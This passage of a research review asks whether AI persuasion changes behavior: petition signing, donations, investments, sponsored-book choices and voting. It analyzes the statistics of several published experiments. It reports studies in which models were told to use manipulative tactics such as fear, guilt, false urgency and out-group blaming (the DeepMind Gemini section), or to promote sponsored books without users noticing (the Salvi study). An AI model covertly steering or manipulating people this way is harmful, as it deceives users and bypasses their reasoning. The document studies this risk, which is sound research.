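The correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing was only 0.18, lower than expected if attitude change leads to action. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of five AI models and three kinds of prompt, it was 0.05. Information-heavy prompts did best or nearly best on attitudes, as in earlier research, but worst on signing. The researchers conclude that findings about attitudes may generalize poorly to behavior.

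Costello and colleagues had found a similar gap. An AI that promoted conspiracy theories raised participants' belief in them but barely changed their mock social media posts. Participants also rated this AI as more informative and collaborative than one that debunked the theories. People may hesitate to repeat a conspiracy theory in public even if they now believe it more, whereas few would be embarrassed to sign a petition for trees.

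### What 15 conditions and eight strategies can show

For a correlation, each condition counts as one observation, no matter how many people it contains. The second experiment had 9,950 responses but only eight strategies to compare. To calculate a confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. With r = 0.18 and n = 8, z is 0.18 and its standard error is 0.45. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.69 to 1.06, which converts back to correlations from −0.60 to 0.79. The interval in the first experiment runs from −0.47 to 0.55.

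The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive link, no link, or a negative one. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 conditions would detect it only about half the time, and one with eight strategies about a quarter of the time. Pooling the two results gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51, so a very strong link is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible.

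The conditions' effects on signing were also too similar to reveal much. They spanned only 7.5 points, and a good part of that could be chance. If between 30% and 70% of people sign, the signing rates for eight equally effective strategies with 1,000 people each would typically span about 4 points by chance. For fifteen equally effective conditions with about 430 people each, they would span about 8.

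This kind of noise weakens the measured correlation. If chance accounts for half of the variation between strategies in each outcome, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as 0.25 on average.

The first experiment contained more variety than its 15 conditions indicate, because in one of the three kinds of prompt, software drew the instructions from a pool of 200. But roughly 2,100 people talked with those AIs, or about 11 per prompt, far too few to estimate each prompt's effect. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 either way would take roughly 100 conditions, each with enough people to measure its effect on signing reliably.

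A test based on attitudes could still distinguish a persuasive AI from a harmless one, even if the true correlation between attitude effects and signing effects across the eight strategies were zero. All eight strategies were persuasive. Suppose their effects on support vary around 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and their effects on signing vary around 20 points with a standard deviation of 2.6. Adding a neutral AI, which by definition has no effect on either, would raise the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.8. The petition experiments do cast doubt on whether such a test can rank persuasive AIs by how well they get people to act.

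In both experiments, there was evidence that information changes attitudes without producing as many signatures, a more specific finding than the overall correlation. The researchers' analysis of the correlation was exploratory in the first experiment but preregistered in the second. Information-heavy prompts may have ranked last on signing by only a few points, however, and the AIs that used them probably still collected many additional signatures.

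### Conditions and people

As with ratings of how persuasive a message seems, attitudes and actions can be correlated across people even when their correlation across strategies is zero. For example, people who support a petition are presumably more likely to sign it than people who oppose it, even if the strategies that change attitudes more don't produce more signatures.

Suppose four people's support for a petition is 20, 40, 80 and 95 out of 100, and they sign only if their support is at least 90. A conversation full of facts raises their support to 40, 60, 84 and 95, an average increase of 11 points, but still only one person signs. A different conversation leaves support at its original levels but makes signing feel more urgent, so that people now sign at 75 or above, and two people do. In both cases the strongest supporters are the ones who sign, even though only the conversation that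 left attitudes unchanged added a signature.

A company that wants to know which of its models is best at getting people to act needs the correlation across models or strategies. Predicting whether a person whose opinion has changed will go on to act requires data on individuals, which are difficult to interpret because people whose support rises during a conversation may have been more open to the cause to begin with, and might have signed the petition anyway.

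### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people want, from mobilization, which gets people to act on what they already want. The AIs in the petition experiments seem to have persuaded some people and mobilized others. Support rose mainly among participants who did not yet back the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

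Most of the additional signatures can come from people whose opinions hardly changed. Suppose that 60% of participants are supporters and AI raises their signing rate by 28 points, while it raises the rate among everyone else by 7 points. The overall effect is

0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 7 = 19.6 points,

and supporters account for 86% of it. A long list of signatures collected this way would show that the AI had found and activated existing agreement, and would say little about a shift in public opinion. It would also suggest that the effect depends on the cause. An AI collecting signatures for an unpopular petition would have fewer supporters to mobilize.

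However, part of this pattern comes from the scales. In the first experiment, supporters were people who had initially rated the petition above 5 out of 7, so they could move up by one step at most.

Something similar happens with signing a petition. Suppose a conversation multiplies everyone's odds of signing by 2.7. A person with a 50% chance of signing then has a 73% chance, a gain of 23 points. A person with a 5% chance rises to about 12%, a gain of about 7 points. The AI could therefore appear to work mainly on people who were already close to signing, even if it multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount.

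A ceiling could even hide a link between attitudes and action. A strategy might turn firm supporters into passionate ones, so that many of them now sign. But if they chose 7 on the 7-point scale both before and after, the strategy would seem to have no effect on their attitudes. Leaving out everyone who started at 7 would remove the ceiling from the ratings, but it would also remove many of the people most likely to sign. A better test would use a finer scale and ask supporters how important the issue is to them and how strongly they feel about it.

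### What earlier research found about attitudes, intentions and actions

For decades, psychologists have studied the gap between what people say and what they do, mostly by comparing intentions with behavior. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that people's intentions explain 18% to 23% of the variation in their behavior. Most of that evidence is correlational. In experiments, medium-to-large changes in intention lead to only small-to-medium changes in behavior.

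Researchers disagree about whether such figures are reassuring. In 2025, Dablander and colleagues criticized a large comparison of climate messages for measuring only intentions, arguing that such studies need to measure behavior. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, who had run the comparison, answered in *Reply to Dablander et al* (2025) that intentions predict behavior with correlations of 0.43 to 0.51. Squared, those correlations mean that intentions account for 18% to 26% of the variation in behavior, so the two sides can describe nearly the same evidence as a wide gap between intentions and behavior or as a useful signal.

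Sinclair and colleagues also argue that interventions with larger effects on intentions tend to have larger effects on behavior. They accept that the effects on behavior may be smaller, but consider intentions good enough for deciding which interventions to test next. They think the gap between intentions and behavior is smallest for acts people find easy to control. They cite a correlation of 0.53 for eating less meat, and contrast this with protests and civil disobedience, which can lead to prosecution or injury. Signing an online petition is easier than either, so by their argument the match should be closer than it was in the petition experiments.

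One of the reviews that the petition researchers cite also conflicts with their finding. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found that messages ranked much the same on attitudes as on behavior, and that intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. It covers 317 studies, a much broader base of evidence than a comparison of eight strategies.

The kind of message may explain why the findings differ. The review compared common choices in how to write a message, which usually make only a small difference to persuasion. The strategies in the petition experiments differ more in purpose. Presenting facts about nuclear weapons is mainly meant to change what a person believes, while asking for a series of promises is mainly meant to get the person to act. Attitude change may therefore be a good guide for choosing between two versions of the same appeal, but not between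 an explanation and a push to act.

In one clear case from Saccardo and colleagues' vaccination study, stated intentions ranked the messages incorrectly. Some messages added information about the booster, such as how it differed from earlier vaccines, and another praised patients for having completed their first vaccinations. In an online experiment with 1,774 Americans, these messages raised the intention to get a booster by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale compared with a simple reminder, or nearly 7 points out of 100. Participants also rated them as more persuasive. Among 111,126 patients, the differences in vaccination rates ranged from −0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Even for the most favorable estimate, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 0.9 percentage points.

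A gap between intention and action explains only part of that difference. The online participants were paid to read the messages, while patients received them by text and may have barely looked at them. The petition experiments avoid this problem because they measured the same people's attitudes and actions after the same conversation.

The messages that did help patients resemble the more action-focused strategies in the petition experiments. Messages that told patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccination by about 0.8 points more than simple reminders without that phrase, though this comparison was exploratory. When the researchers added the phrase and a booking link to a doctor's recommendation, the gain was 0.4 points and could have been due to chance.

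The petition experiments measured support but not the intention to sign. Asking "How likely are you to sign this petition?" would have shown where the link between attitude and action weakens. If information-heavy conversations raised support but not the intention to sign, people may have thought the cause was good but a petition pointless. If they raised the intention too, the obstacle was more likely the form, the request for an email address or a lack of urgency. However, asking the question could itself increase signing, because people who say they intend to sign may then do so to be consistent.

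### Signing in a paid survey

Signing a petition just to be polite is harder than giving a higher rating, but demand effects can still influence who signs. Participants had just discussed the petition with an AI and rated the petition twice when they saw a signing window in the same paid session. Many could have guessed what the researchers hoped for, even though the AI concealed its aim. Some may also have thought signing was another survey task.

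The results count against politeness as the main explanation. Changing a rating is the easiest way to please a researcher, since it takes one click and reveals nothing. If participants had mostly wanted to help, their stated support should have risen at least as much as their petition signing, but it rose far less. Similarly, in Ji's experiment on prediabetes messages, people who knew the study's purpose stated stronger intentions but did not search for more information.

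The rating scale's ceiling weakens this argument, because eager supporters may have already given the highest rating and could show goodwill only by signing. Participants may also have signed to avoid disappointing the AI, especially after promising to. The conversation would still have caused those signatures, but the effect might disappear if people had a day to think before seeing the petition.

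Signing a petition is a small inconvenience, since it takes a minute, gives an organization the signer's contact details and may lead to more emails. The researchers did not store names and addresses. This protected participants' privacy, but it also meant the researchers could not check later whether the details were genuine. A participant who wanted to please them without receiving emails could have entered a made-up name.

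Other social scientists also use petitions in surveys. In *Mobilizing Europe's citizens to take action on migration and climate change*, Giebler, Giesseke and colleagues (2025) measured support for petitions in a survey conducted in all 27 EU member states around the 2024 European Parliament election. They studied how people's positions on migration and climate change relate to their willingness to act. This kind of survey puts less pressure on respondents than an AI persuasion experiment does, because they have not just heard several minutes of arguments for the petition.

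Comparing people who took part in both petition experiments with newcomers offers a partial test of demand effects, because only returning participants could expect a petition at the end of the March 2026 experiment. If they responded much more strongly to the persuasive AI than newcomers, familiarity with the procedure might be inflating the effect. A stronger test would separate signing the petition from the survey. Researchers could pay participants, end the session and send everyone, including the control group, a link to the petition a day later. Fewer people in both groups would sign, but those who did would be acting outside the study.

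### After the signature

Neither experiment followed up with participants. Researchers can count petition signatures without a follow-up, but they need one to learn whether signers still supported the cause a month later, did anything else for it, or regretted signing.

Signing a petition might itself make an attitude change last longer, because signers may come to see themselves as supporters and the organization may keep sending them arguments. It might also make the change fade sooner, if signers feel they have done their share and lose interest. Comparing signers with non-signers a month later would not isolate the effect of signing, because signers liked the cause more from the start. Researchers would have to show the petition to a random half of the participants who had talked with the persuasive AI, and later ask all of them about their attitudes.

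The overlap between the experiments provides only a glimpse of what lasted. Six of the eight issues appeared in both, so if software assigned issues independently each time, about

3,171 × 6/8 × 1/8 ≈ 300

people discussed the same petition, or belonged to its control group, in both September and March. Their first rating in March shows where they stood six months after the earlier conversation. Only about 60 of them would have been in the control group in September, though, so the comparison would be too imprecise to detect an effect that was only about 0.15 standard deviations to begin with.

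## Purchases, investments and health choices as outcomes

Some experiments have gone beyond petitions and asked participants to spend, stake or give up money after talking with an AI. The broadest is Google DeepMind's test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in which 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

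### Three kinds of decision

Participants rated a subject from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with Gemini for at least five turns or turned over six cards with short written arguments or reviews. Afterward, they rated the subject again and made two decisions, only one of which involved money.

| Domain | What participants rated | Decision without a cost | Decision involving money |
|---|---|---|---|
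| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as live facial recognition by the police | Sign an anonymous petition | Give part of a bonus (£3, $3 or ₹180) to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser about using the same split for their own savings | Stake an extra bonus (£1 or $1 in Britain and the US) on their split |
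| Health | Preference between a stronger supplement with more risk and a milder one | Consult a health adviser | Give up at least a fifth of their bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The cards gave arguments for one side, as the AI did, so this control group also saw persuasive material. An effect of zero therefore means that the AI was no more persuasive than the six cards, but the AI may still have changed many minds.

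The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. The participants' choices are informative only if they believed these options were real.

The stake in the finance task was also a good bet. A staked pound became £2 if the chosen split gained more than 5% in a supposed replay of past markets, and 50p if it lost more than 5%. In between, it stayed £1. The expected profit is

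(chance of a gain) × £1 − (chance of a loss) × £0.50,

so staking the pound pays whenever a gain is more than half as likely as a loss. A donation, by contrast, is a certain loss to the giver.

### Beliefs and choices side by side

Akbulut and colleagues counted how many participants switched sides or strengthened their views, instead of averaging ratings. Participants who started on the other side had "switched" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started at 50 or on the favored side had "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. This method shows how many people changed sides, but it counts a move from 49 to 51 as a success and a much larger move from 5 to 45 as a failure.

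One version of the AI had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. The other also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. These shares come from the published counts:

| | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
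| **Finance:** switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On public policy, beliefs and signatures rose together, partly because of how signatures were counted. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and a signature counted only if it also matched the AI's goal, so an AI that changes more people's views collects more signatures even if it makes nobody more willing to sign. Assuming everyone who started on the favored side stayed there, about 69% of the card group and 77% of the group with the manipulative AI ended on that side. If those people had signed at the same rate in both groups, signatures would have risen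 by about 4 points, compared with the actual rise of nearly 7.

Neither version of the AI produced a statistically significant increase in donations, but few people in any group gave money, which makes an effect harder to detect. The two AI groups donated at almost the same rate, and pooling them gives a rise of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 4.9. The AI told to manipulate raised the odds of signing by 34% and the odds of donating by 25%, so the cost of donating may have mattered less than the raw percentages suggest.

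The AI had its largest effects on beliefs in finance, where people also staked their bonus more often. But they staked it on their own split between the funds, whichever fund it favored, so someone who ignored the AI and kept everything in the steady fund counted as much as someone the AI had persuaded. Discussing investments for several minutes may simply have made people more confident in their choice. A group that discussed the funds with a neutral AI would have shown how much of the increase came from persuasion.

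The results for switching and for paid trials diverged most clearly on health. The AI told to manipulate got 9 points more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but the difference in paid trials was only 1.3 points (−1.3 to 3.9). The AI given only a goal strengthened preferences less than the cards did. Participants rated Gemini as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it less engaging there.

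The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. They strengthened the preferences of 58% of eligible participants, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The AI told to manipulate strengthened preferences in 59% of cases in health and 49% in finance, so its lead over the cards was 1 percentage point in health and 32 in finance. Ranking the three domains by this lead would therefore partly reflect how persuasive the cards were, rather than how easily people are manipulated in each domain.

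Participants in India took the offered actions on policy and health more often than those in Britain and the US, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This suggests that willingness to act in such a study varies between countries, but because the comparison pools the AI groups with the card group, it does not show that the AI had more influence in India.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

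Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the AI tried to manipulate people (propensity) separately from how often people changed their minds or acted (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another AI search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies by the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies by the AI given only a goal.

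Despite this gap, the two versions had nearly the same effects on policy beliefs, signatures and donations. More than tripling the share of manipulative replies made no detectable difference. The comparison is less stark for whole conversations, however. If tactics occurred independently in each of five replies, the chance of meeting at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84% with the first version and

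1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37% with the second.

Many people in the supposedly milder group would thus have met a manipulative tactic as well.

A company that only counted tactics would judge the first version far more dangerous, even though the two versions had about the same outcomes. The researchers want both tactics and outcomes measured because they consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning harmful even when it fails.

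The researchers also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where people did not move toward the AI's position, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other sources of information were more common where they did. These correlations can't show which tactics work, because the AI may have appealed to guilt after people resisted. The counts are also rough, because the AI that searched for tactics was correct on 95% of the clear cases but agreed with human raters on only 57% of the difficult ones.

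### A free book and a hidden sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book at the researchers' expense from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

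| How participants found the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| From a chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| From a chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and results did not differ significantly among them. Putting the sponsored books in a chat made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to promote them raised their share by 34 percentage points.

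A choice like this avoids two problems with agreement scales: people who already strongly agree can't score any higher, and people who have answered once might want to stay consistent with that answer. Without labels, participants did not know which books the researchers had marked, so they could not deliberately pick one to help the study. Only 22% of those who used the openly promoting chatbot reported noticing any bias. Some may have followed its advice out of politeness, but that would have meant accepting a book they liked less.

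A drawback of measuring choices is that they can change even when preferences barely do. Someone who likes two novels almost equally may switch for a minor reason, and that switch counts as much as a change in a strong preference. The chatbot also wrote the descriptions people chose from, and those for sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Some participants may have picked the book they knew most about without becoming attached to it.

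To see how much people valued the book they chose, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. In the different groups, 30% to 39% of people kept the book. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. If 35% of people kept their book whether or not it was sponsored, about 21 in every 100 people who talked with the promoting chatbot would have kept a sponsored book, compared with about 8 in every 100 who used the search engine.

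The groups kept their books at similar rates, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction, but the test is too imprecise to establish that. Promotion changed the choice of roughly 39 people in 100 compared with ordinary search. If those 39 were less attached to their book and kept it 25% of the time, compared with 35% for everyone else, the overall rate would fall by only about 4 points (0.39 × 10). A comparison between two groups of 400 could miss that difference, because it is uncertain by more than 6 points either way.

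The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a promoting chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first, and hardly changed in the search group. Most people who had kept a book therefore still kept it minutes later, after learning about the promotion.

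Nobody received a book through the study, because the researchers discovered logistical problems after collecting the data. Instead, they paid the retail price in cash to participants who had chosen to keep a book. Participants had made their decisions expecting a book, so the change does not affect the results.

### Smaller effects and null results

AI did much less to change environmental habits. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), an MIT study, compared 1,200 real Americans with two groups of the same size simulated by a language model, one based on the real participants' profiles and the other on invented ones. Everyone either read a fixed text about climate change and plastic or discussed the subject with a chatbot for five rounds.

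Doudkin and colleagues analyzed the answers of 1,129 real people, mostly self-reports of beliefs, intentions and consumption. On a scale of sustainable consumption converted to 0 to 100, real people moved by about 2 points, simulated versions of them by 14, and invented people by 25. Among real people, chatbots rarely did better than a fixed text. That text was itself persuasive, so the chatbots and the text could both have had an effect that comparing them would miss. But people's answers changed little from before to after, so a large shared effect is unlikely.

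Participants reported their use of single-use plastic before and after the session. A habit can't change in a few minutes, so a shift in their answers could be a sign that they were trying to please the researcher. Real people's answers stayed practically the same, while the simulated people's moved by around 20 points. This is mildly reassuring about human participants, though people may be more willing to adjust an opinion than to misreport a fact. It is also a reason not to use simulated people to predict how far real ones will move.

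*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* compared donation appeals written by GPT-4.5 with human-written ones in two experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants. The human writers were 16 people trained in behavioral science in the first experiment and 164 ordinary Americans competing for a bonus in the second. Each participant read six short posts for real cancer charities and could divide a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves.

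In the first experiment, the average AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human-written post received 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they amount to 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. Every participant saw both kinds of appeal and had one small budget, so giving more to one charity usually meant giving less to another. The experiments show that AI-written appeals attracted a slightly larger share of the money, but they can't show whether the appeals increased giving at all, because there was no comparison group that read no appeals.

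In a third study of giving, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, even though participants rated the AI as more convincing and trustworthy than the human. If advisers encouraged some people to give and others to keep their money, the effects could have canceled out in the average. The AI that competed with professional canvassers had a single aim, and it raised donations.

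### Cost, privacy, delay and the chance to undo a choice

What a choice can show depends on how much is at stake. In the first experiment with donation appeals, 90% of participants gave away part of their ten cents, so the decision mostly reflected which charity they preferred. The book experiment is more informative because participants first chose for free and then had to give up a dollar to keep their choice. Varying the sum across participants would show how much money outweighs the persuasion.

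In the policy experiments, signatures were anonymous to the public, but participants made every choice on the researchers' platform, so a wish to look generous or cooperative to the researchers could still have influenced them. Researchers could reduce this influence by giving each group its own discount code or donation link and recording only group totals. They could then no longer link a person's choice to their earlier ratings, and they would need more participants for the same precision.

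Participants also made their choices within minutes of the persuasion. This timing suits studies of impulse purchases inside a chat. It is less informative about choosing a pension plan or a supplement that someone must keep taking, because people have weeks to forget the argument or hear a better one. To study those decisions, researchers would need to wait before asking participants to choose.

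Whether people can reverse a choice affects how readily they make it and what researchers can learn from it. DeepMind's participants could not change their investment split after saving it, so the experiment cannot show whether they regretted it. Salvi and colleagues asked about the book again and found that some people changed their minds after learning of the promotion. Shops could track such changes of mind through returns, and subscription services through cancellations. Sales minus returns would be a better measure of lasting persuasion than sales alone, but only if returning the product is easy, because otherwise some people will keep things they no longer want.

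## Votes and shares: the outcomes hardly anyone has observed

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns elections and social media, but researchers have rarely observed whether a conversation with an AI changes who votes or what people post. They have seldom observed behavior of any kind. Of the 17,422 participants in the comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, about 94% were in comparisons that measured attitudes, 2% were in one that measured an intention, and 4% were in the only one that measured behavior, the quiz with prizes for accuracy. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the experiments with real petitions and donations, but those experiments did not observe votes or public posts either.

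Nearly half of the 17,422 participants came from one project, whose researchers tried to calculate what their survey results would mean in an election.

### From a survey answer to the price of a vote

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much a campaign would pay to persuade one American voter. Its first experiment had 5,198 participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some of them that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

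By the yes-or-no measure, 38% of the effect remained. The researchers also averaged three related questions on 5-point scales, and on that average the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points, so 57% remained. The retained shares can differ this much because the yes-or-no measure covers only one of the three questions and counts only people who switch to agreeing.

The cost estimate uses the 5 points from the follow-up:

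cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact / (survey effect × share of that effect that survives outside the survey).

| | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | $0.05 per viewing | $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation |
| Survey effect after five weeks | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share assumed to survive outside the survey | 1% | 100% |
| Effect per contact | 0.05 points | 5 points |
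| Cost per persuaded voter | $100 | $48 to $74 |

Campaign professionals put the price of a thousand viewings at $50 in the 2024 election. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram-style advertising through Meta and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including 5 cents for running the AI. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39. Dividing each cost per conversation by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

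The project later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives that version's range as $48 to $75.

### The assumptions between the answer and the ballot

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the assumptions about exposure. Survey participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, whereas YouTube viewers can look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain with a real advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median, the estimated cost of an advertisement would be about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100.

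Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. If both methods lost the same share of their effect outside the survey, the advertisement would be 48 to 74 times cheaper. At its lowest price and with its full survey effect, the chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of theirs. It is reasonable to assume some difference, since a person who types replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage with the chatbot than the survey participants, so assuming the full 5 points is generous.

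The cost per persuaded voter also depends on what counts as a conversation. The researchers counted anyone who wrote at least one message, while the typical survey participant wrote four. Of the 102 people who chatted for a dollar, 73 wrote at least twice. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73.

The cost per persuaded voter also depends on how long before the vote the conversation takes place, and the 5-point effect assumes a gap of about five weeks. With the immediate effect of 13 points, conversations through Prolific would cost $18 per persuaded voter. If only 15% of that effect remained, as in the ten-month follow-up of the British experiments, the cost would be about $120.

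The calculation also relies on honest answers. If one of the 5 points came from participants who wanted to please the researchers or repeat an earlier answer, the lowest price would rise from $48 to $60.

The last assumption is that a changed opinion is a changed vote. Chen and colleagues asked people about tuition and described those who changed their answer as "net new votes". This would be nearly right in a referendum on tuition in which everyone voted. But suppose that in an election between candidates, 60% of the persuaded people vote, and the issue decides the choice of one in four of those voters. Only 15% of the changed opinions would become changed votes, and the price per vote would rise from $48 to $320. The same correction applies to advertisements, so it raises the price of a vote without changing the ranking of the methods.

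Reaching enough people is also difficult. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked with all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta ad, fewer than 1% wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, about 57,000 would change their minds. Under the researchers' assumptions, a YouTube ad shown to the same number of people would persuade about 65,000.

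### Newer models against campaign advertisements

AIs and campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants. In the first of two experiments, the AIs raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds.

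The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, due to a technical fault. The researchers had to use the advertisement's effect from their 2025 study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The AIs' effect was 13.6 points, which is 3.9 points larger than the unadjusted figure and 7.7 points larger than the adjusted one.

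The second experiment had no advertisement and tested four models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The standard errors of these averages range from 2.9 to 5.1 points because the effects varied widely between topics and between the two sides of each argument.

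Better models may not be the only reason the AIs became more persuasive than the advertisements. In the first 2026 experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as in 2025, and it had different instructions. All the effects are changes in the share of people who agree, not changes in average ratings.

Chen and colleagues measured these attitudes immediately after the conversation. If the 20.3-point effect on tuition faded as the 2025 effect did, about 7.8 points would remain after five weeks, and a conversation through Prolific would cost $31 per persuaded voter instead of $48. Using the median expert's view of advertisements makes a larger change, from $100 to $7.

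The transcripts suggest another reason to observe behavior. An AI rated each conversation for ten persuasion strategies, and the one most strongly associated with attitude change was urging people to act, such as by calling a representative or signing a petition. The causation may run the other way, since the persuading AI may suggest action mostly to people it has already won over. The outcome was a rating, so it can't show whether anyone took the suggested action.

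### Who voted, and for whom

In the United States, researchers can check whether a person voted because states record who votes in each election. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized experiments, describes a study of phone calls before the 2014 midterms in which researchers matched participants to Colorado's voter records. About 54% of the control group had voted. Among people callers had already reached once, a second call close to the election raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points.

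Voting records don't show whom a person voted for. Researchers can ask people afterwards, with all the problems of self-reports, or they can randomize whole voting districts and compare the official counts. Official counts avoid those problems but are insensitive to small effects. If 1% of a district's voters talk with a chatbot and 5% of those change their vote, the result moves by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the normal differences between districts.

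Turnout is easier to check but still takes very large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of d in a share p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.01, that is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 per group. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

| Change in turnout | People needed per group |
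|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1.8 points | 12,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.25 points | 630,000 |

Voter records can also reduce the sample a study needs, because they show who voted in earlier elections. Researchers can adjust for past turnout much as they adjust for a participant's first attitude rating. If past and present turnout correlate at 0.6, the required sample shrinks by 36%, from 39,000 to about 25,000 per group.

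The smallest effect in the table is realistic. Northeastern University (2026) reports that campaign text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 points. Automated phone calls have had similarly small effects. Kling and Stratmann found three extra votes for every thousand people called in 2014. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* reports that a recorded call had no effect on turnout or preferences in a study of 463,529 Republican voters in Texas.

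Changes in attitude may not predict even the direction of changes in turnout. In a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey (*Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, 2024) told people that both parties oversee elections. Trust rose by 5 points, but turnout fell by 1.4. They suggest that moderates felt less need to vote once they trusted the process. If half of the voters were in each group, the unadjusted standard error would be about 0.85 points, so the estimated fall in turnout is imprecise.

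Effects found in surveys can also disappear in the field. AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment in Texas during the 2024 election. A campaign to build confidence in elections increased neither general confidence nor turnout among conservative voters, although similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments.

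### Chatbots and real elections

As of early December 2026, no published field experiment appears to have checked voter records after people had contact with a chatbot built on a large language model, in the 2026 midterms or any earlier election. Researchers may still publish results from the midterms, which took place a month ago.

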